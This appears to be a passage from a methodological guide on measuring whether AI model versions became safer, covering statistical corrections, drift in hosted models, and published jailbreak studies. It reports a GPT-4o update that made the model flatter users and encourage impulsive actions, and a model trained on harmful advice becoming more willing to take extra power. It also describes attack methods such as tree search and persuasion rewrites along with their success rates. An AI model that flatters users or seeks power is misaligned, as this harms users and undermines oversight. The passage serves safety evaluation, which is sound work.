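Comparing two versions is even harder. Suppose attacks succeed three times in 500 attempts on version 1 and never in 500 attempts on version 2. If the versions are equally vulnerable, three successes would all fall on version 1 by chance one time in eight. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on version 2's attack success rate, the same rate observed for version 1.

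### Testing many categories at once

Testers usually want results for each type of harm and each attack method, and every extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm. If a test covers 20 independent categories and none has really changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will cross the 5% significance level. When Kaplan drew two sets of answers from each of 40 model configurations and compared each configuration with itself, two of the 40 comparisons showed a "significant" difference in self-interested answers.

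The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 categories and a 5% significance level, a result must have a *p-value* below 0.25%. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. It is unrelated to an input's success probability *p*.) Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first that isn't small enough. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the categories it flags.

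Suppose the four smallest p-values among the 20 categories are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.7% and 3%, and the rest are large. The tester would report four changes without a correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Holm's method. A developer choosing which categories to investigate might prefer the longer list from Benjamini–Hochberg, but a developer about to announce a regression in a particular category should use Holm's method, which is stricter. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, applies either correction to every comparison the tester runs. Correcting only for the results someone chose to publish would be too lenient.

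Pooling the categories into one test avoids the problem but can hide a change in a single category. In a preliminary study, two of the seven tendencies Kaplan tested shifted clearly, but the overall score didn't move. Kübler and colleagues suggest three ways to combine the categories. The first pools all the changed verdicts and works best when the model has become slightly worse everywhere. The second takes the largest decline in any category and simulates how large it would be by chance. The third, Fisher's method, combines the categories' p-values and falls between the other two. If a tester reports a decline whenever any of the three methods finds one, the chance of a false alarm can be up to three times as high.

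A category noticed for its large change will probably show a smaller one when tested again. In Kaplan's preliminary study, harmful training lowered one score by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions for that tendency and found a fall of 12 points. The first estimate was very uncertain, so the two results are compatible, but a smaller second fall is what regression to the mean would predict. Testers should likewise check a surprising category with new attempts and leave the original attempts out of the second estimate.

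Choices made during the analysis can also produce a finding. Sarkar measured some prompts more than once and had to decide which measurement to keep. Two reasonable rules for deciding gave different figures for four of the eight models, and the headline result differed by seven percentage points between them. Writing down the rule before seeing the results prevents a tester from choosing the more convenient one, even unintentionally.

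### "No significant change" and "no worse"

A test may find no significant change because it was too small to detect one. Suppose attacks succeed in 20 of 200 attempts on version 1 and 22 of 200 on version 2. The one-point difference is far from significant, but the 90% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably consistent with the data, runs from a four-point improvement to a six-point deterioration. A developer who announced that safety hadn't changed would be ignoring a possible rise in the attack success rate from 10% to 16%.

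To show that the new version is no worse, the developer must choose a *margin*, the largest deterioration it would accept, and show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. With a margin of two points, the test above fails. If attacks instead succeed in 300 of 3,000 attempts on version 1 and 306 of 3,000 on version 2, the upper end of the interval is about 1.5 points, and the test passes. A developer needs about 2,800 independent attempts per version for an 80% chance of passing if the true rates are both 10%.

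A change can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. With 50,000 attempts per version, a rise from 10% to 10.5% is significant but well within a two-point margin. Whether the developer should accept that rise depends on the harm. A two-point margin might be reasonable for mild insults, but it would permit a twentyfold increase in an attack that now succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

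The developer should choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any test will pass with a wide enough margin. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval, which lets readers apply their own standard. Kaplan also gives a reference margin of five points but acknowledges not having set it before the measurements.

Even a convincing result of this kind applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice of which three-quarters was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model declined extra power or resources 1.2 points less often than a copy trained only on sound advice. The 95% interval ran from a 3.2-point fall to a 1.4-point rise, well within the five-point reference. With reasoning off, the model declined them 30 points less often than the copy.

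## When a hosted model changes under the same name

Kaplan could switch Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning on and off because the model is downloadable. With a hosted model, the provider may decide how long the model reasons, and can change this and much else without changing the model's name. If the library tested Folio-2 in January and tests Folio-3 today, the difference between the two results includes the effects of any changes the provider made to its service in between.

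### What a model's name covers

A *product name*, such as the Folio app, refers to whichever model the provider currently runs behind it. An *alias* is a name that the provider redirects to newer releases, so a program that requests "folio-latest" may reach Folio-2 in January and Folio-3 in June. A *snapshot* is a dated release that the provider says it will not alter. Each snapshot has its own weights, but users reach them only through a *served system*, which includes the provider's filters and instructions, software, chips, numerical precision, and the *routing* of requests to servers.

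| | Example | What a user can fix | What the provider can change unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | The Folio app | Only the options the app offers | The model and all its settings |
| Alias | "folio-latest" | Nothing, except by naming a snapshot instead | Which release responds |
| Snapshot | "folio-2, 3 March" | The choice of release | The system around the weights |
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Everything if they are downloadable, nothing if they are hosted | Hosted weights, if it breaks its promise |
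| Served system | Weights, filters, instructions, routing, software, chips and precision | The user's own system prompt and any settings the provider exposes | Everything else |

Naming a snapshot is the best protection an outside tester has, but the tester has to trust the provider not to change it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that developers, researchers and regulators all rely on fixed releases staying the same but have no practical way to check. Even if the weights are unchanged, a provider can alter the model's behaviour by adding a filter or moving to different chips.

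### Documented changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) is the best-known study of changes over time. It is now dated, but the dispute over its results is still instructive. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, which looks like a severe loss of ability.

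The June snapshot called almost every number composite. (The paper gives the share as 99.7%, but the two figures it adds come to 98.7%.) Half the numbers in the test were composite, so a model that always answers "composite" would score 50%. The June snapshot was right on 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites. The March snapshot had worked through the problem step by step, as the prompt asked, in responses averaging 638 characters, while the June responses averaged four. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, the March snapshot scored 59.6% and the June snapshot 51.0%.

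Most of the drop therefore came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to one instruction, so the test is weak evidence that the model had become worse at mathematics. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that critics had noticed a similar bias towards one answer. The change still mattered to anyone whose software relied on that prompt, although users could have avoided it by choosing the March snapshot by name for as long as OpenAI offered that snapshot.

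In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began the update on a Thursday and finished it on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. Someone who tested ChatGPT daily could have tested the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt and the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o.

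OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't proactively announced it. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. An archive of jailbreaks probably wouldn't have revealed the change either, since the harmful behaviour appeared without anyone attacking the model.

Faults in a provider's servers can also change a model's responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces several weeks of worse responses from its Claude models to three such faults. From 5 August, one fault sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during the worst hour on 31 August. The share was much lower for users who bought access through Amazon, where it peaked at 0.18%, or Google, where it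 stayed below 0.0004%.

A fault like this could distort a safety comparison. Suppose, using invented success rates, that an attack succeeds 10% of the time on unaffected servers and 50% of the time on faulty ones. If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, the overall success rate is 10.3%. If 16% do, it is 16.4%, and a tester would see a six-point regression in a model whose weights hadn't changed. Anthropic reports no effect on safety, but another of its faults sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. If that token would have begun a refusal, the model might have complied instead.

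The company's own evaluations didn't detect the problems users were reporting. According to a notice quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, one episode affected Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in late August. Anyone who tested the model only during those hours would have had no obvious reason to doubt the results.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes made in 2026 to Claude Code, a programming tool built on its models. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep responses short, which lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three by 20 April and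 says that customers who used the models directly through its API were unaffected.

After these changes, Claude Code still defaulted to "xhigh" effort for Opus 4.7 and "high" for older models, so a tester who accepts the defaults compares two effort levels as well as two models. Kaplan's results with reasoning on and off suggest that the difference in effort could affect safety, although nobody has shown this for these two levels.

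Other changes are harder to explain from outside. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an alias, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This is the most direct evidence here that drift can affect safety, but Kaplan notes that the study doesn't state how precise its measurements were.

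### Testing whether a model has changed

An outside tester can check for a change by collecting responses to the same prompts at two different times and testing whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Checking for exact matches doesn't work, because responses vary even when the provider has changed nothing.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a version that needs only text. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token. The test then compares the average counts within each set with the average between the sets:

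$$D = \bar{k}_{\text{old,old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old,new}}$$

Suppose two old responses to a prompt share 12 of their 50 tokens on average, two new responses also share 12, and an old and a new response share only nine. Then *D* is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be similar and *D* would be close to zero. To find out how large *D* could be by chance, the tester pools the responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates *D*. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the model has changed.

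In simulations with 25 prompts and ten responses to each, this test had a median power of 77.4% to detect watermarks and reductions in precision. Power was much lower for the smallest reduction, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test had less than 20% power to detect 8-bit versions of smaller models. The median is therefore a poor guide to how well the test detects any particular change.

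In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to four of Meta's Llama models on commercial services. They compared 31 *endpoints*, each a single model served by a single provider, with the weights Meta had released, and found that 11 differed. At a 5% significance level, 31 endpoints that matched the released weights would produce one or two false alarms on average, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 11. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights by more than a different model would have.

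The released weights served as the reference there. For a closed model, the only possible reference is a set of earlier responses, which a tester has to collect before the model changes. An archive could include several responses to each of a few dozen harmless prompts, collected on the same day as the attacks.

The *rank-based uniformity test*, described in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), compares a hosted model with a local copy and needs only one hosted response per prompt. The tester generates many responses to each prompt on the local copy, scores every response, including the hosted one, by how highly the local copy ranked its tokens, and finds the hosted response's position among the local scores. If the two models are the same, the hosted response is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so over many prompts the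 positions should spread out evenly. A cluster at one end indicates a change. The test works with ordinary user prompts, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise an audit and send those requests to the genuine model. It can't be used on a closed model, because the tester needs the weights to run a local copy.

Log-probability tracking uses the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities, which the response text doesn't show but some providers return with it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return, ten times on each of two dates. They average each token's log-probability on each date, measure how much the averages changed, and use random splits to judge whether the change is larger than chance would produce.

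They compared the methods on 290 altered copies of five small models. They measured each method's AUC, the chance that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915 and could detect a single step of further training, while Model Equality Testing reached 0.670. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025 OpenAI returned them for up to 20 tokens and Anthropic for none.

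The team then sampled 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. The frequency of likely changes varied by provider. Fireworks had nine in a combined 4.1 years of tracking across 14 endpoints, while Chutes had 11 in 13 years across 71. The method can't identify the cause, which may be new weights, new software or different chips.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from text alone by using prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost tied. They send many short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one first token. A very small change to the model can break such a tie. If a prompt used to produce "I" and "The" about equally often and now always produces "I", the model or the system around it has probably changed. Finding enough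 of these prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services they tested. Finding them would probably be harder on a deterministic server, where repeated requests give the same token even when two are nearly tied.

| Test | Access needed | Power | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, plus earlier responses or the weights | Median 77.4% with 250 responses | Under $1 per endpoint | 5% per test |
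| Rank-based test | Text, plus the weights | Higher than Model Equality Testing in its developers' trials | One hosted response per prompt, plus many local ones | 5% per test |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | AUC of 0.915 | $0.14 a year for hourly samples, against $146 for Model Equality Testing | Set by the tester |
| Near-tied prompts | Text | Similar to log-probability tracking | About a thirtieth of other text-only tests | Set by the tester |

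The false-alarm rates apply to a single test, so someone who tests an unchanged model every day at the 5% level will get about 18 false alarms a year. They also assume that the hosted model should behave identically to the reference. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers serve the same weights with different default temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts. A test that accepts only one set-up may flag them all as having swapped the model.

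The company therefore recalibrated the tests to tolerate a range of legitimate settings. Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test then had no power to detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model. The company's own method looks for individual responses that are very unlikely under the claimed model. For each of the 26 honest endpoints, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. With 10% substitution, it had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 cases and none in one of the others. However, the company was comparing its own method with rival tests it had adapted, and its method needs the model's weights. The rival tests' failure to detect partial substitution is still relevant to safety testing, because Anthropic's routing fault also affected only a fraction of requests.

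Cai and colleagues also found that the text-only tests they tried had trouble detecting small or deliberately hidden changes. They suggest secure hardware that can prove to a user which model is running, but a provider would have to install it and let outsiders check it.

### Why a detected change may not matter for safety

These tests compare wording. Near-tied prompts are especially useful because their responses reveal changes too small to affect most others. If Folio-2 refuses an attack by a wide margin, a small change that breaks a tie on another prompt will not alter the refusal. A detected change may also make the model safer, for instance if the provider has trained it on recent jailbreaks.

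The opposite error, missing a real change, is more serious. Suppose the provider removes a filter that blocked role-play attacks. The harmless prompts never triggered the filter, so the responses to them stay the same and no test in the table detects the change, even though role-play attacks now get through. Changes to weights are easier to notice. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code, their test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. A change to a filter or to the routing may not affect responses to unrelated prompts.

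Some changes also appear only at certain settings. In Kaplan's experiment with reasoning on and off, the model's internal activations shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice in its training grew, but its answers with reasoning on hardly changed.

A tester can apply the same statistical idea to safety by comparing verdicts on archived attacks instead of wording. Such a test ignores changes that don't matter for safety, but it needs more data because a verdict carries much less information than a whole response. Detecting the fall from 10% to 7% in the earlier example takes about 1,350 attempts per version, while 250 responses are enough to detect some changes in wording. It makes sense to run the wording test often and repeat the attacks whenever it finds a change. If it finds none, the tester still can't assume that January's success rate holds today.

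### Running the old version again

The most reliable way to deal with drift is to test the old version again alongside the new one, as a *concurrent control*. Suppose archived attacks succeeded 12% of the time on Folio-2 in January. Today they succeed 9% of the time on Folio-2 and 6% on Folio-3. The apparent gain of six points has two parts:

$$12 - 6 = (12 - 9) + (9 - 6)$$

Three points separate the versions today, and the other three separate Folio-2 today from Folio-2 in January.

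This calculation assumes that the library used the same inputs, settings, number of tries and judge in both of today's runs. It also assumes that each model name refers to a fixed snapshot. If the library used an alias, the provider might already have redirected that alias to Folio-3, and the library would be comparing Folio-3 with itself.

The three-point gap shows which service resists these attacks better today, regardless of what has changed since January. Crediting the gap to the model assumes that both versions run behind the same filters and on equally sound servers. If the provider put a new filter in front of Folio-3 only, the gap may come entirely from the filter.

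The fall from 12% to 9% may also be a real improvement. Suppose the provider added a filter to both versions in March that stops a quarter of otherwise successful attacks. Users of Folio-3 are then six points better protected than users of Folio-2 were in January, but part of that gain comes from the filter. Without it, 8% of attacks would succeed on Folio-3, because three-quarters of 8% is 6%, and Folio-3's advantage over Folio-2 would be four points instead of three. If the library has also changed its judge since January, re-judging the stored responses will show how much of the fall that change explains.

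Chance may also explain some of the differences. With 400 independent attempts in each run, a gap as large as the one between 12% and 6% would occur about 0.3% of the time if the true rates were equal. A gap as large as the one between 9% and 6% would occur about 11% of the time. A library that compared only January's Folio-2 with today's Folio-3 would report a clear improvement, but the fairer comparison, 9% with 6%, is inconclusive. Pairing the verdicts input by input might resolve this without more attempts.

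The library should also *interleave* the runs by sending each input to both versions close together in time and choosing at random which goes first. Suppose it tests Folio-2 in the morning, when 0.8% of requests for either version reach faulty servers, and Folio-3 in the afternoon, when 16% do. Using the success rates from the earlier example, the measured success rate is 10.3% for Folio-2 and 16.4% for Folio-3, even if the models are equally safe. If the library interleaves the runs evenly over the day, both rates are about 13.4%. The fault still inflates both rates but no longer creates a difference between the versions.

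Interleaving can't correct for a fault that affects only one version, such as the routing fault that affected requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4. But if the library records the time of each request, a sudden jump in one version's results may reveal the fault. The library should also spread requests over separate sessions. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user whose request reached a faulty server was likely to be sent back there, and 100 attempts in one session could all be affected.

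### After the old version is retired

Once the provider withdraws Folio-2, the library can still re-judge the stored responses and compare them with new responses from Folio-3. It can't draw any more responses from Folio-2, so it can't find out whether an attack that worked once was a fluke, run a fresh attack on both versions, or test the labeled cause of an attack's success by changing one factor. It also can't tell how much of the difference between January's results and today's comes from drift.

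Earlier repeats of the test help with the last problem. If the library had run the same attacks on Folio-2 every month until its retirement, and the success rate had ranged from 9% to 13%, then Folio-3's 6% would be lower than every monthly result. The gain would be three to seven points, depending on the month, before allowing for chance. If the library has only January's 12%, it should report a six-point difference between two services at two dates.

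A downloadable model can act as a partial control. The library could run its archive on a stored copy in January and again today, with the same software and settings. If the success rate on this unchanged model also falls from 12% to 9%, the library's own tools or judge have probably changed. If it stays the same, the tools are probably sound, but the provider's service may still have changed.

The most useful time to test is between the announcement of a retirement and the shutdown, while both versions are available. The library's maintainers should interleave runs of the two versions, draw several responses per input, and keep the failures as well as the successes. They can also use these overlaps to compare versions that were never available together. If Folio-3 scores three points below Folio-2 in one overlap, and Folio-4 scores two points below Folio-3 in the next, Folio-4 is about five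 points below Folio-2. The uncertainty grows with each step. If each gap has a standard error of 1.2 points, the total has one of about 1.7. The sum also assumes that the gap between Folio-2 and Folio-3 would have been the same under the conditions of the second overlap.

How much notice a provider gives therefore limits what outsiders can learn. They could learn more if the provider kept the weights of retired models and let auditors run them, because an auditor could then draw new responses from Folio-2 years later. Reproducing the service that the library tested in January would also require the provider to keep the filters, the system prompt and a record of how it ran the model.

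## What published comparisons between versions found

A developer who calls a new version safer than the last may mean that fewer archived attacks succeed against it, that fewer fresh attacks succeed, or that no important category of harm has got worse. A version can be safer in one of these senses but not another. Suppose the library's archived attacks succeed 60% of the time on Folio-2 and 10% on Folio-3, and fresh attacks succeed 30% and 25% of the time, but fresh attacks that seek a reader's borrowing history succeed 2% of the time on Folio-2 and 12% on Folio-3. Folio-3 is safer in the first two senses but not the third, so a library that cares about its readers' privacy might reasonably keep Folio-2.

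The third sense requires the developer to decide in advance which categories matter and how much decline it will accept, because chance alone will usually make some category look worse.

### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra's study of Google's Gemma models provides evidence on all three senses. Its search for attacks began with 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and combined them with six strategies, such as role-play or a claim of authority, and six encodings, including plain text. For each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm, the search kept the attack that a judge scored highest, then altered and recombined these attacks. Mitra ran three searches on each Gemma generation from different random starting points, and each search ran for 200 rounds of 50 attacks.

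A success rate in this study is the share of combinations for which the best attack found produced harmful content, not the chance that a single attempt works. The table gives averages over the three searches, except for the plain requests, which Mitra sent once to each model.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (billions of parameters) | 7 | 9 | 12 | 31 |
| Success of plain requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
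| Success of fresh attacks | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Fresh attacks on cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Fresh attacks on misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

Against fresh attacks, Gemma 3 was less safe than Gemma 2, and Gemma 4 was the safest of the four. The difference between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 could easily be due to chance. Gemma 3 also did worst on the plain requests, so its weakness doesn't depend entirely on the search for attacks.

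Gemma 4's good result did not extend to every category. It resisted nearly all attacks on cybercrime and all those on chemical and biological weapons, but misinformation attacks succeeded about seven times as often as on Gemma 1. A developer that promised no deterioration in any important category could not have claimed this for Gemma 4 if it counted misinformation as important. The size of the deterioration is uncertain because the three searches on Gemma 4 gave very different results for misinformation. Results for copyright varied even more, with a success rate of 69.4% in one search and 2.8% in each of the other two.

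Mitra then replayed each archive on the other three generations. The archives included failed attacks, so each replay should be compared with the archive's success rate on the generation it was developed on, not with 100%. Attacks developed on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. This is a large improvement in the first sense of "safer".

Replay rates were low in every direction, from 1.4% to 7.9%, even when attacks from newer generations were replayed on older ones, so a low rate is not in itself evidence that weaknesses were fixed. Gemma 4 had the lowest rates, between 1.4% and 2.8% for all three archives, which fits its good result against fresh attacks. Mitra treats this ordering as only indicative because the differences are small compared with the variation between searches.

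#### What the revision changed

The first version of the paper defined success more loosely. Under that definition, replayed attacks succeeded 49% to 52% of the time on Gemma 1, 44% to 46% on Gemma 3 and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4, so old attacks seemed to work widely until Gemma 4. When Mitra also required harmful content for success, replayed attacks rarely worked on any generation. This made the replays much weaker evidence that Gemma 4's improvement extends to attacks developed on earlier models. The four generations ranked in the same order under fresh attack with both definitions.

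Mitra also withdrew two p-values, 0.030 and 0.032. They came from a permutation test, which pools the six results from two models and counts how many of the 20 ways of dividing them into two groups of three give a difference at least as large as the observed one. The actual division and the same division with the groups swapped always count, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Because of how it compared decimal numbers, the original software had missed some divisions that gave exactly the observed difference. The range of results for Gemma 3 does not overlap with the range for Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, so the correct p-value for both comparisons is 0.10.

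#### Size and the judge

The generations also differ in size, and Gemma 4 has more than four times as many parameters as Gemma 1. This doesn't matter to someone choosing between these four models, but it could explain some of the improvement that might otherwise be credited to Google's safety training. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images as well as text, and Mitra suggests that this change may have disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 accepts images too, so adding images doesn't inevitably cause the problem. Other possible explanations for Gemma 3's result are a different mix of training data, a different method of safety training, or a more capable model that gave the search more to exploit.

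The judge was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Mitra had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model check 52 of the highest-scoring responses, and it confirmed 34 of the 46 that the smaller judge had called harmful. If 74% of the smaller judge's harmful labels were correct for every generation, Gemma 3's rate would fall to about 25% and Gemma 2's to about 14%, and the order of the generations would stay the same. But the larger judge confirmed 18 of 21 responses on cybercrime and only five of ten on copyright, so the correction would probably differ between generations. The check also gives almost no information about harmful responses that the smaller judge missed, because that judge had flagged nearly all the responses checked.

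### Three Anthropic models

Franco's study of Anthropic's models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, is much larger, with 7,826 harmful goals. It used two attack methods on all three models. In the tree search, an attacking model writes several prompts, continues with those that a scoring model rates as promising and drops the rest. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model rewrites each request once, using a tactic such as an appeal to authority, and doesn't receive the target's response.

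| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

By these figures, Fable 5 was safer than Opus 4.8 against fresh attacks, and Fable 5.1 was less safe than either. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is better supported because Franco tested both in the same round, with the same attacking model and scorer.

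Fable 5.1 came months later, after Franco had replaced the attacking model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, with a 27-billion-parameter version of the newer Qwen3.8. In the tree search, the scorer had also changed, from Qwen3.7 Max to the attacking model itself. This change affected which prompts the search pursued and which responses reached the panel of five judges, so it could have moved the result in either direction.

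Franco gives three reasons for thinking the new attacking model doesn't explain the whole regression. First, the two attacking models are similar in size and origin. Second, a stronger attacking model shouldn't make a target look safer, yet tree-search attacks on child safety succeeded less often on Fable 5.1 (5.5%) than on Fable 5 (10.2%). Third, it should raise success by about the same factor in both methods, but Franco describes the gap between the two Fable models as large for persuasion and "exactly zero" for tree search once attempts without a reply are excluded.

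The last of these is weak, because Franco's own results put the tree-search gap at 2.3 points, not zero, and there is no reason to expect equal effects. A persuasion attack depends entirely on one prompt, while a tree search can recover from a badly written one, so a better prompt writer could help the persuasion attack more. Still, persuasion succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1, and a change that large is unlikely to come only from replacing one mid-sized Qwen model with another.

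Franco suggests settling the matter by attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacking model. For persuasion, sending the stored prompts from the first round to Fable 5.1 would work almost as well. Those prompts don't depend on the target's responses, so both models would get exactly the same attack. This would take one query per goal, 7,826 in all.

#### Models that don't reply

Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of attempts, and an empty response can't count as harmful. When Franco excluded these attempts, tree search succeeded about as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Much of Fable 5's advantage against tree search therefore came from not replying. The persuasion attack's success rates still differed widely across the three models.

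The more useful figure depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the empty responses are refusals by the model or the provider, they protect people, and the rate over all attempts is the right measure of safety. If some are empty because the hosted service Franco used to reach the models lost the text, that rate makes Fable 5 look safer than it is.

Excluding empty responses also makes the models harder to compare, because each model's rate then covers a different set of prompts. Fable 5 may have returned nothing for the most dangerous prompts and replied to milder ones. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts to which all three models replied. Over both attacks, the success rates among attempts with a reply are about 6.3% for Opus 4.8, 4.9% for Fable 5 and 10.7% for Fable 5.1, so excluding empty responses at least doesn't change the order of the models.

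#### Categories that moved in opposite directions

The attack success rate fell from 9.24% against Opus 4.8 to 0.28% against Fable 5 in cybersecurity, and from 10.78% to 5.15% in child safety. Franco reports that Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 in every category, but the study counted more successful attacks against Fable 5 in one category, information and politics (41, compared with 37 against Opus 4.8). A difference of four could easily be chance. Within that category, though, misinformation attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time against Fable 5, the highest rate of the three models.

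Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the attack success rate for criminal and economic harms rose from 1.7% to 13.5%. The rate for child safety barely changed, from 5.15% to 5.02%, because two large changes nearly cancelled out. Tree search became about half as successful, while persuasion went from one success to 34.

### Older attacks on newer models

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 11 published jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting prompts on four Llama models and eight GPT models. Their results were more encouraging. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within each model family.

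The test was probably closer to a replay than to a fresh attack. When a method needed a target or a helper model to write its prompts, the team used either Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini, both now old. Prompts tuned on Llama 2 would probably work less well on later Llama models even if those models were no safer, as happened with Gemma in Mitra's replays. Developers have also had time to train their models against published methods. The finding supports the claim that newer models resist older attacks, but it is weak evidence about attacks designed for the newer models.

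Differences in ability also affect the results. Attacks sometimes succeeded less often against small models because the models couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak and produced something incoherent or off topic. If newer models are better at following instructions, complicated jailbreaks should work on them more often, so a fall in the success rate is some evidence of better safety training.

JailMeter counts an attack as successful only if the response shows an understanding of the harmful question and answers it completely. By this standard, several attack methods did much worse than their original papers had reported. Some methods reword a request so heavily that its meaning changes, and the target answers a different, harmless question. A judge that checks only for refusals would count this as a success.

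The team scored the 12 models with a small judge model that agreed with human labels on 95% of 330 responses. All 330 came from GPT-4o-mini, as did much of the judge's training data, so the judge's accuracy on the newest models' responses is unknown.

In another experiment, the team gave the StrongREJECT judging instructions to four OpenAI models in turn. GPT-4o-mini identified about a quarter of the successful attacks, while the more capable GPT-5.1 identified none. A tester who switched from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.1 between evaluating two versions of a model would report that every attack had stopped working.

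### Security flaws in generated code

Safety can also change between versions when nobody is attacking the model. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary programming tasks to 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases per family, and checked the resulting code for security flaws. They collected 100 programs from every model for each of 119 tasks, or 380,800 in all.

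The verdicts came from running the programs. One test checked whether a program did its job, and another fed it an input designed to exploit a particular flaw. This avoids the problem of a language-model judge making different mistakes on different versions. The team could also more safely reuse old results for four retired or older models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google no longer offers.

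The team measured the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and are secure. With one try per task, this gap is the share of programs that work but have the flaw. With 50 tries, it is the share of tasks for which the model produces at least one working program but no secure one. The table gives the percentage-point change in the gap since each family's first release, using the largest model in each release. A negative number is an improvement, and changes in brackets are not statistically significant.

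| Family | Second release, one try | Second release, 50 tries | Third release, one try | Third release, 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | −6.5 | −11.4 | (−2.7) | −10.7 |
| OpenAI | −20.5 | −18.1 | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| Qwen | (+0.5) | +7.4 | −5.0 | (−3.3) |
| Z.ai | (−1.4) | +4.2 | −4.6 | −7.7 |

The number of tries changes which releases appear to have improved. Google's third release was much better than its first with 50 tries, but not clearly better with one. Qwen's second release got worse with 50 tries and hardly changed with one. It could probably no longer write a secure solution to some tasks, while its average program was about as secure as before. One try is closer to what a programmer gets by accepting the first answer, and 50 tries test whether the model can produce a secure program at all.

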